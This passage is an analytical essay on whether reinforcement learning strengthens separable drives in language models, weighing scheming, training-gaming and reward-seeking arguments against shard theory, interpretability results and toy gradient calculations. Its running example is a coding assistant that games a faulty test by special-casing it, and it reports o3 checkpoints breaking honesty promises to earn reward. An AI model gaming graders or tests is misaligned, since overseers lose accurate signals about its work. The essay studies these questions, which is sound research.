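# Whether Gradient Descent Selects Among Distinct Drives in a Neural Network

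## The claim that drives compete for reward

Developers train large language models by gradient descent, in which a program measures how well the model did on a batch of examples, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have improved the result. People who write about AI safety often say that a model comes to hold several drives, perhaps one to help its user and another to score well in training, and that training strengthens whichever earns the most reward. This description matters most in arguments about scheming, where an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. According to these arguments, if gaming the training process earns more reward than plain helpfulness, training will strengthen the drive to game it.

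A drive in this sense is a lasting internal tendency to bring about some kind of outcome, which explains what a model does across many situations. A disposition is a pattern in what the model would do across situations, whatever the internal cause, so researchers can establish one by testing the model without looking inside. The competition argument depends on a stronger claim, that one network contains several drives distinct enough for reward to favour one over another.

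### What training changes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while the model answers a question. The activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they differ with every input. If a network has a drive to help, the drive must somehow be in the weights, because the activations disappear once the answer is finished. When the drive influences an answer, though, it should show up in the activations.

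Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights and $L(\theta)$ for the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone grew a little. A gradient step moves all the weights at once, a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how short.

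Training usually starts with predicting text. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI progress, describes this stage and the next. Early on, a model has something closer to reflexes than to goals; for example, it outputs "you" after "Pleased to meet". By the time it can predict roughly an internet's worth of text, it can play the part of almost any author. Developers then train it to respond to instructions, which, on this account, "bakes in a basic personality and 'drives.'" The scenario's example is a drive to understand tasks clearly, which a model acquires because understanding a task makes success more likely. The scenario keeps "drives" in quotation marks, and its fictional researchers suspect that talk of an AI's "true goals" is a massive oversimplification.

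Two methods do most of the work after text prediction. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the answer they want. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $a^*$, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(a^*|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(a|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $a$, so each step makes the target more probable. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answer $a$, a grader gives it a reward $R$, and the simplest policy gradient method takes the step

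$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta R \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a|x)$$

Answers that earn a high reward become more probable. (In practice developers usually subtract an average score from $R$, so that an answer below the average becomes less probable.)

The formulas look alike, but the methods differ in where the answer comes from. A supervised target may be something the model would hardly ever have written, whereas a rewarded answer came from the model's own processing. The formula has terms only for the prompt, the answer, the reward and the weights, and none for the model's reasons, even though the answer's origin can make the update seem to reward a drive inside the model. Those reasons can still affect the update, because the gradient depends on how the weights produce the answer. Two networks that give the same answer in different ways will generally receive different updates.

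### Two reasons for one answer

Suppose a company is training a coding assistant by reinforcement learning. A user asks it to repair a function that checks whether a date is valid. An automatic grader tests the repaired code and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The assistant repairs the function correctly and receives a reward of 1.

Either of two drives could have led it to write the same code. H, for wanting to help, is the drive to make the user's program work. G, for gaming the grader, is the drive to get a high score, and a correct repair was the surest way to get one.

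H and G lead to different behaviour when a test is wrong. Suppose one test requires the function to accept 30 February. An assistant driven by H writes correct code, fails the test and tells the user that the test is faulty, while an assistant driven by G adds a line that returns the result the test requires. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difficulty that a model pursuing the grader's judgement and a model pursuing the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model has an internal picture of its grader and lets its beliefs about what earns reward guide its behaviour. Under this definition, a model can consistently earn high reward without being a reward-seeker.

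One model might also have both motives. The central case in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* is an AI that largely wants to help but has a "drive to score well" that makes its safety work sloppy. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, distinguishes two ways a model could combine goals. In a weighted compromise, both goals count in every decision, so the coding assistant would cheat on a test only when honesty would lower its score enough. In an if-else compromise, the goal it follows depends on the context. For example, the assistant might follow H in ordinary conversation and G whenever it sees a test suite.

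### Training-gaming and scheming

Training-gaming means behaving so as to score well in training because it is training. The definition doesn't specify why the model cares about the score. In the introduction to *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) requires a training-gamer to understand the process that is training it and to optimise for reward on the episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to care about consequences. He calls a training-gamer a schemer if it does this to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The best-known kind of schemer seeks high reward to keep training from modifying its goals.

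A network could learn to special-case awkward tests without representing a grader at all, so the line that makes the assistant's function accept 30 February is not yet evidence of scheming, or even of training-gaming. The assistant is training-gaming if it adds the line because it knows it is in training and wants a high score. It is also scheming if it wants the score only so that developers will deploy it with its aims intact and it can then gain power. G covers both cases because it doesn't specify why the assistant wants a high score.

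Carlsmith's subjective estimate is that there is about a 25 percent chance of scheming in a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat better than human level and trained by standard methods. His most basic reason for concern is that if doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming, while the other goals compatible with good performance are much more specific. This argument compares whole models that training might produce, not drives competing inside one network. But he also describes training as landing on such a goal and then reinforcing it, or as actively pushing a model's motivations towards one, and both descriptions require an account of what it means to strengthen a goal. He thinks goal-directedness in real models will quite likely be "messy" in a way that would make it hard for training to replace one goal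 with another while keeping the rest of the machinery working.

### Four premises

Kokotajlo argues that training would favour something like G. Insofar as a model tries to do anything other than get reinforced, it will sometimes score lower in training than it would if it cared only about reinforcement, and training will then modify it to care more about reinforcement. The faulty date test is one such case. He also raises the objection that a sufficiently accurate grader might never create one.

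Suppose such circumstances do arise. To conclude that G will grow inside the network at the expense of H, one needs four further premises:

- P1: The network contains separable drives.
- P2: An update strengthens the drives that produced the rewarded behaviour.
- P3: Each drive has its own share of the reward, so reward selects among them.
- P4: Strengthening one drive leaves its rivals unchanged or weaker.

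A toy model built to fit these premises makes it easier to see what they ask for. Let two numbers, $w_H$ and $w_G$, fix how much each drive counts, and let the assistant choose an answer $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\big(w_H\, h(a) + w_G\, g(a)\big)$$

where $h(a)$ is 1 if the answer helps the user and 0 if it does not, and $g(a)$ is 1 if the answer passes the tests and 0 if it does not. Start with $w_H = 2$ and $w_G = 1$. On the task with the faulty test, allow only two answers: the honest repair, which helps but fails, and the special case, which passes but does not help. The assistant picks the special case about 27 percent of the time. When it does, it earns a reward of 1, and the policy gradient step raises $w_G$ by $0.73\eta$ and lowers $w_H$ by the same amount. With $\eta = 0.1$, the chance of the special case goes from 27 to 30 percent after a single rewarded attempt,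 and further attempts push it higher.

When a task has sound tests, a correct repair both helps and passes, and the only alternative does neither. Rewarding the repair raises both numbers by about $0.05\eta$ and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so selection between H and G happens only on tasks with faulty tests.

This picture is simple mostly because it starts by defining $w_H$ and $w_G$. A real network has billions of unlabeled weights, and it may use many of the same ones to work out what the user wants and what the grader will check. Shard theory describes a network as a collection of learned influences that become active in particular contexts. These influences could also gain or lose strength, but they need not correspond to H and G. The coding assistant may instead have a single mechanism that amounts to "write the sort of code that gets accepted", which one observer would call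 H and another G, a possibility that P1 rules out.

People who use this picture explicitly say something close to P2. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), reinforcement increases the influence of the "cognitive patterns" that "voted for" the rewarded action. Even in the toy model, this wording needs care. If $w_G$ is 0, G has no effect on the assistant's choices. Rewarding the assistant for a correct repair on the task with sound tests still raises $w_G$, because G would have favoured that repair. P2 refers to the drives that produced the behaviour, which are not the same set as the drives that would have favoured it.

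As for P3, the grader in the example gives one score for the whole answer, not separate scores for H and G. In the toy model we can still calculate how much of the update goes to each drive, and the amounts differ wherever the drives favour different answers. Where they favour the same answer, as on the sound tests, reward gives no basis for preferring either drive. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar picture in arguing that reinforcement learning tends to amplify whichever motive dominates at the start, and that it cannot select between an aligned policy and one that complies only under oversight when the two agree on the training data.

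In the toy model, raising $w_G$ does not by itself change $w_H$, so P4 holds automatically and is easy to overlook. In a network with shared weights, strengthening G might also change H. The changes that make an assistant better at working out what a test suite checks for may also make it better at working out what a user needs. A step that strengthened G would then strengthen H as well, and might also strengthen tendencies unrelated to the task.

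### What hangs on them

If all four premises hold, whether training favours G over H is an ordinary empirical question. Researchers could answer it by measuring how often the tests are faulty, how often the assistant tries the special case, and how much more reward it gets when it does. Developers could also remove G's advantage by repairing the tests.

If the premises fail, the question of whether an update strengthened G may have no definite answer. Two researchers could agree about every weight before and after the update, and about everything the assistant would write in any situation, and still disagree about whether G was strengthened. Nothing in the network would settle the disagreement. An assistant that learns to special-case tests would still be a problem for its users, whether or not it has a separable drive to do so, and Carlsmith's argument from the variety of possible goals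 does not depend on P1 to P4.

The conclusion can also survive the failure of one premise if it is restated. If P1 fails, for example, researchers can still say that training strengthened a certain disposition, and measure the change. Højmark and colleagues did this with checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents that implied opposite things about what the grader rewards, then gave the copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards task completion, and 9 percent of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. These results come from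 a single environment, and the upward trend was clearer on some tasks than on others. But the finding concerns how far behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, so it would hold even if G did not exist in the network.

Similar repairs are possible if the other premises fail. If P2 fails, one can drop the claim that the update rewards the drives responsible and ask instead which changes to the weights make the rewarded answer more probable. If P3 fails because H and G receive the same reward on every training example, training may still end up nearer to one than to the other, but the explanation would have to be where the network started or which solution gradient descent reaches more easily. If P4 fails, the claim becomes one about whether all of an update's changes together make the coding assistant more likely to accept 30 February.

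## What would make something one drive

Testing P1, the premise that the network contains separable drives, requires a way to count them. There are at least six ways to do this, and they can give different counts for the same network.

Any of these conditions could be what makes H, the coding assistant's drive to help, and G, its drive to score well, two drives:

- Behaviour: the simplest set of goals that predicts the assistant's choices, across actual and hypothetical situations, includes both a working program and a high score.
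- Functional role: the network has a state that combines with beliefs about how to make the program work and makes those actions more likely, and another state that does the same for the score. States that play the same role count as one drive.
- Representation: the network has separate internal states that stand for the two goals, and each guides what the assistant does. Every such state counts as a drive.
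- Intervention: some change to the network strengthens or removes the behaviour typical of H and leaves that of G alone, and some other change does the reverse.
- Location: the weights through which H influences choices do not overlap with the weights through which G does.
- Learning history: leaving out some training examples would have prevented H but not G, and leaving out others would have prevented G but not H.

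The behavioural criterion includes the word "simplest" because a single contrived goal, such as "help, unless there is a test suite, in which case pass it", can always replace two natural ones. The criterion is close to a philosophical position called interpretationism. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes this as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Representationalists also look for an internal state with the right content and the right role. If a user mentions a personal fact and the model refers to it later, an interpretationist might credit the model with a belief on that basis, while a representationalist would also look for a representation of the fact that plays a role in the model's processing.

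Finding that a network represents a goal's subject matter does not show that it has a drive toward that goal. *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* distinguishes a network that encodes the concepts "harm" and "humans" from one that encodes a desire not to harm humans. Likewise, any competent coding assistant probably represents test suites, whether or not it has a drive to pass them.

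The intervention criterion needs separate measurements of the two drives. The task with the faulty test can't supply them, because it allows only two answers, and making one more likely makes the other less so. Let $b_H$ be how often the assistant fixes a bug that no test covers, and $b_G$ how often it satisfies a formatting check that affects its score but doesn't matter to the user. The criterion then requires a change to the network for which

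$$|\Delta b_G| \ge \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |\Delta b_H| \le \varepsilon$$

and another for which the same holds with H and G exchanged. Someone has to choose $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ and the kinds of change that are allowed. The last choice matters most here, since a researcher might construct an edit by hand that no training step would ever make.

### Three hard cases

Consider three assistants whose workings we know completely.

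In the matched pair, the assistant works out both whether the program will run correctly and whether the tests will pass. Every test in training was sound, so the two calculations always favoured the same answer. Some tests are now faulty, and the assistant writes the honest repair for some of these and the special case for others. Both calculations depend on understanding the code, so they use mostly the same weights, but a researcher can suppress either one by editing the activations.

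In a network with a shared planner, a single mechanism searches for actions that reach whatever target it is given. Supervised fine-tuning on conversations taught the network to supply the planner with the target "the program works". Reinforcement learning later taught the network to supply "the tests pass" instead whenever there is a test suite. This is one way to build the if-else compromise that Kokotajlo describes.

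In the duplicate case, two mechanisms in different parts of the network both check whether the user's program will work, and either is enough to produce a good repair. One formed during supervised fine-tuning and the other during reinforcement learning. The assistant has no drive to raise its score.

| Criterion | Matched pair | Shared planner | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 2 | 2 | 1 |
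| Functional role | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Representation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Intervention | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Location | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Learning history | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The matched pair counts as one drive by location, because the two calculations use overlapping weights, and by learning history, because no training example taught one calculation without the other. The shared planner counts as one drive by location because both targets work through the same machinery. The duplicate counts as two drives by location but one by the intervention criterion, because switching off either mechanism doesn't change the assistant's behaviour.

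The descriptions give every relevant fact about the three assistants, so more research on such a network would not resolve these disagreements. To count its drives, we would have to say what we wanted the count for.

The competition argument narrows the choice of criterion. Behaviour and functional role give the same numbers in the table, but only functional role lets us ask which drive produced a particular repair. On a task with sound tests, the matched pair would have written the same code from either motive, and its choices elsewhere don't determine which motive produced the code. P2 assumes that this question has an answer, because it concerns the drives that produced the rewarded behaviour. Whether P4 holds for their rivals depends on what happens when training changes the weights. Establishing P1 by behaviour alone therefore does not yet provide a version of it that the rest of the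 argument can use.

### Propositional modularity

Philosophers debated a similar question about an earlier generation of neural networks. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if certain networks are the right models of human memory, then beliefs do not exist. They focused on beliefs but held that the argument extends to desires and other attitudes with content.

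They begin by saying that people ordinarily treat beliefs and desires as functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help to cause behaviour. They call this set of claims propositional modularity. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one such state while the rest stay much the same, and that one can be active while another is idle. In their example, Alice wants to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and going to the office would serve both desires. On the common-sense view, it is possible that only the second desire made her go, although the first would have been enough on another day. The coding assistant is in the same position when the tests are sound, with H and G in place of Alice's two desires.

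To show what a network without such states would look like, Ramsey and colleagues trained one with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added sentence.

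Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets the argument out in four steps, which amount to the following:

1. The network has no discrete parts that one can interpret as representing single propositions.
2. So the representation of a single proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role in what the network computes.
3. Common sense psychology holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
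4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, common sense psychology is false.

The same reasoning would apply to drives. If nothing in the coding assistant corresponds to G alone, it makes no sense to ask whether G or H produced the repair, and P2 refers to nothing.

One reply denies step 1. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory so that nobody could find the sentence by looking there, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and no other. A trained network might also store propositions separately but in a form that is hard to see. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they think the critic has to show that it is likely.

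They find two accounts of what the hidden states might be less convincing. If a belief is the activation pattern a sentence produces in the hidden units, it lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people keep beliefs for years without using them. If a belief is instead the disposition to produce that pattern, it lasts long enough but is no longer discrete, because the same weights underlie all the network's dispositions and one can't be active while the others are idle. A drive faces the same difficulty, since it lasts in the weights but has to affect some answers and not others.

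Egan rejects step 2. It follows from step 1 only if a representation must be a discrete part of the network to cause anything, and she finds no argument for that in the original paper. She compares a belief to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. To a molecular geneticist the gene is a single thing with a distinct effect, although the chemical structure that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemical theory. A belief could likewise be discrete in psychology and scattered in the network. She also cites a small distributed network by Forster and Saidel in which one representation can be added or deleted by itself. Forster and Saidel present it in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994) as a counterexample to the idea that all representations stored in the same units and connections must be active together. The counterexample succeeds only if the parts that switch on and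 off separately really are distributed, since nobody doubts that a network can keep separate things in separate places.

I take Egan's point about step 2 to be correct as far as it goes.

Her defence lets us say that G caused an answer even if no part of the network implements G alone. It can therefore rescue the question in P2, but it leaves P4 open, because the weights that implement G may also implement H.

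### Editing a goal in a maze

Experiments can partly answer whether trained networks contain hidden discrete states. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find a goal inside a network. It studied an existing network of 3.5 million weights, trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes steers to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. This case resembles the matched pair because seeking cheese and seeking the corner earned much the same reward in training.

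The network behaves as if it has two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. The team tried to predict which way the agent would go in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the two separate at some square. A statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from that square, was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". So the choice depends on the maze, although the three distances leave much of it unexplained.

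The team then examined the activations about halfway through the network, which form 128 grids called channels, each 16 by 16. By eye, they picked out 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test these channels, they ran the network on one maze while replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable move at the deciding square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly, but not only, by encoding where the cheese is.

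Setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to each target square, so that long paths were not penalised. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. If we count mechanisms by location, then the single goal of reaching cheese has several, like the duplicate.

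They also tried to strengthen and weaken each goal. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

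This is some evidence that interventions can separate the drives, but it doesn't meet the criterion. Where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, less movement towards the cheese can mean more towards the corner, so a change in the choice doesn't show that the other drive stayed the same. The edits also may not have changed a drive. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. An agent that no longer detects cheese will stop walking to it even if its drive to reach cheese is intact, just as Alice would stay at home if she thought the office was closed. The 11 channels may hold something closer to a belief about where the cheese is than to a desire for it.

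Even on that reading, the channels are interpretable states with their own effects. Ramsey and colleagues could not find such states in their small network, but training can evidently produce them. It is much harder to establish how often this happens in a language model, where the goals have no position on a map.

### Features that depend on the tool

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are properties that the model represents as directions in activation space. (These directions can overlap.) A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

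$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and it says how much of one direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, goes into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The function $\sigma$ keeps the entries from being negative and sets most of them to zero. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and $S(f)$ penalises the use of many latents at once. Some versions add a further term or enforce sparsity directly. Researchers then work out what a latent stands for by reading the texts on which it is active. They choose the number of latents, called the dictionary size, before training starts.

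If this procedure uncovered the network's own basic units, researchers could count drives by representation fairly easily. They could list the units, find the ones that stand for goals, and check which of those guide behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the procedure finds such units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller ones).

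Earlier work had found that features split as the dictionary grows. One latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If splitting were all that happened, a larger dictionary would describe the same things in more detail.

To see what else changes, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching, and measured the reconstruction error. Adding some latents increased the error because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already had, so these had to replace their counterparts. Others reduced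 the error because they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. The 1,536-latent dictionary had 657 latents with no close match in the 768-latent one, including one for the phrase "make sure".

Larger dictionaries have a different problem. They may contain one latent for "blue square" in place of separate latents for "blue" and "square". Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with only one active, and the penalty on active latents favours the nine. To look for such compounds, the team trained a second SAE on the directions found by the 49,152-latent dictionary. The second SAE described each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, astronomy,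 German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only descriptions of the parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

The breakdown explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The study covered two fairly small models and none of the largest SAEs. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes to find the one that suits the task.

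Counting drives by representation could therefore give different totals for the same coding assistant, depending on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one latent for passing tests, while a larger one might split it into a latent for what the tests check and another for whether the task is scored. A still larger one might have a latent just for scored Python exercises. All of these could be correct descriptions of the activations, but each would suggest a different list of candidates for G. Researchers could choose among them by checking which latents let them change $b_G$ without changing $b_H$, but the count would then depend on the intervention criterion, with its chosen thresholds and permitted changes. The same test could favour much coarser units, such as the personas a model adopts, if editing finer ones always changed several dispositions together.

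## What a reward update strengthens

The best-known defence of P2, the premise that an update strengthens the drives that produced the rewarded behaviour, comes from shard theory. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started this research programme to explain how rewards in training shape an agent's values. They accept something close to P2 but draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it. They argue that if reward strengthens whatever led to it, it will strengthen a drive to get reward only in an agent that was already acting on thoughts about reward, and most agents in training are not.

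### Reward as a chisel

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) begins with someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. These might include the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see friends. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would also grow stronger, and over time they might come to care about reward for its own sake. But receiving a reward does not by itself create such thoughts.

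The essay gives the artificial example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is processing information about trash and cans, so the reward strengthens computations about them. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because no reward has ever followed a decision it made for the sake of the button. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. He doubts that training will usually produce one, though he expects intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values related to reward.

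*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) proposes that reward builds up shards, which are context-dependent influences on behaviour. When a baby happens to get a lollipop into its mouth, the sugar sets off inborn reward circuitry, which strengthens the computations that were running at the time. Udell suggests that the circuitry might strengthen every computation that ran in the last 30 seconds, except those already running before that. This would also strengthen any random twitches. Udell calls this splash damage and expects most of it to have no lasting effect, because twitches don't reliably precede reward. The theory doesn't have a good explanation for why people get better at credit assignment as they grow older, and Udell guesses that the theory will probably not work out.

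A shard can be anything from a reflex to a planner that schemes against other shards, so the definition doesn't help count drives. But shard theory suggests how reward could distinguish H from G on a task with sound tests. Suppose one copy of the coding assistant repairs the date function while working out what the user needs, and another writes the same code while working out what the grader will check. Both receive a reward of 1. On Turner's account, the update strengthens H in the first copy and G in the second. In the toy model, by contrast, rewarding the repair raised $w_H$ and $w_G$ equally, because each drive's contribution depended only on the answer.

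### A correction

The essay originally described reward in policy gradient methods as reinforcing antecedent computations, meaning those that ran before the reward. In November 2022 Turner added a note saying that this is not true in general. Turner changed the text to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and thereby "chisels cognitive grooves" into the agent. But the essay still contains the sentence "what reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it".

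The note gives no counterexample, but a small calculation supplies one. (The derivation that follows is not Turner's.) Suppose the coding assistant has just written a repair and must either submit it or ask the user a question first. Four computations bear on the choice. Let $a_i$ be how active computation $i$ is on this input, and $w_i$ how strongly it pushes towards submitting. The probability of submitting is

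$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i a_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The assistant submits and receives a reward $R$. Since $\partial \log p / \partial w_i = (1-p)\,a_i$, the policy gradient step is

$$\Delta w_i = \eta R\,(1-p)\,a_i$$

With $R = \eta = 1$ and the values below, the sum is 1, so $p$ is about 0.731 and $1-p$ about 0.269.

| Computation | Activity | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
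|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program will work | 1 | 1 | +0.269 | 1.269 |
| The tests will pass | 0.5 | 1 | +0.134 | 1.134 |
| The request is unclear | 0.5 | −1 | +0.134 | −0.866 |
| The table needs formatting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The step raises the probability of submitting to 0.803. Three computations were active before the reward, but the reward strengthened only two of them. The third had pushed towards asking a question, and its weight moved closer to zero, so it now pushes less. Udell's 30-second rule would have strengthened all three, because it depends only on timing and not on which way each computation was pushing.

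The calculation arguably refutes only the wording that Turner withdrew, because the third computation did not lead to the reward. But the narrower wording also has a problem, because computation $i$ contributes $w_i a_i$ to the decision, while the size of its update depends on $a_i$ alone. Suppose only two computations are active, one with a weight of 3 and an activity of 0.3, the other with a weight of 0.1 and an activity of 1. The first supplies nine tenths of the push towards submitting, but its weight grows by 0.081, while the other's grows by 0.269. A computation's weight can grow even when it had no influence on the choice, as G's did in the earlier toy model when $w_G$ was 0.

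The formula measures a marginal effect. A weight grows in proportion to how much a slight increase in it would have raised the probability of the rewarded action. This often identifies the computations that produced the action, because a computation that made submitting more likely would usually have a stronger effect with a larger weight. But P2 is about what caused the behaviour, and the formula measures only what a change in a weight would do.

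The factor $1-p$ is another problem for the idea that training strengthens whichever drive earns the most reward. The largest change in the table shrinks to 0.01 if the assistant was already 99 percent likely to submit, but the same activity produces a change of 0.95 if it was only 5 percent likely to submit. A drive that dependably earns reward therefore hardly grows, while a single rewarded action that the model would rarely have taken can change the weights a lot.

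A positive reward can also weaken the computations that led to it. When developers subtract the average score $b$, the update uses $R-b$ instead of $R$. Suppose the repair earns 0.6 and the assistant's attempts at this task average 0.8. Every change in the table is then multiplied by $R-b = -0.2$. The two computations that favoured submitting weaken by 0.054 and 0.027, and the one that opposed it strengthens from −1 to −1.027. If every attempt at the task earns a reward of 1, $R-b$ is zero and the update changes nothing, however much reward the drives behind those attempts have produced.

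### Computations that were barely active

So far the activities have been fixed numbers. In a real network they depend on earlier weights, which the same update also changes. Suppose a computation has a smooth gate, so that its activity is

$$a = \sigma(v x + c)$$

where $x$ is some property of the input, $v$ is the weight that connects it to the gate, and $c$ is a constant. After a rewarded action with $R = 1$, the two weights change by

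$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1-p)\,a, \qquad \Delta v = \eta\,(1-p)\,w\,a(1-a)\,x$$

Say the assistant has a computation about how the grader works, with $w = 5$, $x = 3$ and an activity of only 0.02. It contributes 0.1 to the decision, and other computations supply the remaining 0.9. A single rewarded step with $\eta = 1$ adds about 0.005 to $w$ but about 0.079 to $v$. The activity goes from 0.020 to 0.025 on the same input. The computation had little to do with the answer, and the update has started to switch it on. (If $w$ were negative, $v$ would shrink, and the update would close the gate of a computation that opposed the action.)

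The weights that feed a unit can receive a substantial gradient even when the unit's activity is exactly zero and it contributes nothing to the answer. This can happen in GPT-2, which uses a function called GELU inside its layers. GELU gives 0 for an input of 0 but has a slope of one half there. If a function instead gives 0 over a whole range and the input lies inside that range, the slope is also 0 and the weights behind it do not change. Similarly, a line of reasoning that the model could have written but did not adds nothing to the update, which contains a term only for the answer the model produced.

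A weaker form of Turner's claim about thoughts of reward still holds. The thoughts need not have helped earn the reward, but the network must already have weights that could produce them in rudimentary form, and using those weights more must make the rewarded answer more likely. Turner comes close to this in a footnote to his essay, where he explains that the idea of reward strengthening existing thoughts is about how a network's current weights shape each update. He thinks a network is easier to change in ways that build on what it already has. For example, someone who runs away from wolves can learn from one frightening bear to run away from large furry animals.

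For a language model this condition is easy to meet. A coding assistant has read a great deal about test suites, grades and rewards before reinforcement learning starts, and its prompts may include the tests themselves. Turner considers the objection that an agent might think about reward early in training, and answers with the example of a robot that puts away trash in a blue room. He argues that we have no more reason to expect the robot to think about reward than to expect it to think "if I put the trash away, the wall will be blue". This is a fair answer for a robot with random weights, but the essay says that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way that Turner had not yet tried to analyse.

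### Training on honest answers

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Call the reasoning $c$ and the final answer $y$. The policy gradient then uses

$$\log \pi_\theta(c, y|x) = \log \pi_\theta(c|x) + \log \pi_\theta(y|x, c)$$

and multiplies both terms by the same reward. A grader may look only at $y$, but the update makes $c$ more probable too, whether or not the answer depended on it.

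This could lead to reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. The usual explanation is that training rewarded similar hacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave this explanation for hacking in the leading models. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) asked whether hacking could increase even if every final answer in the training data was honest.

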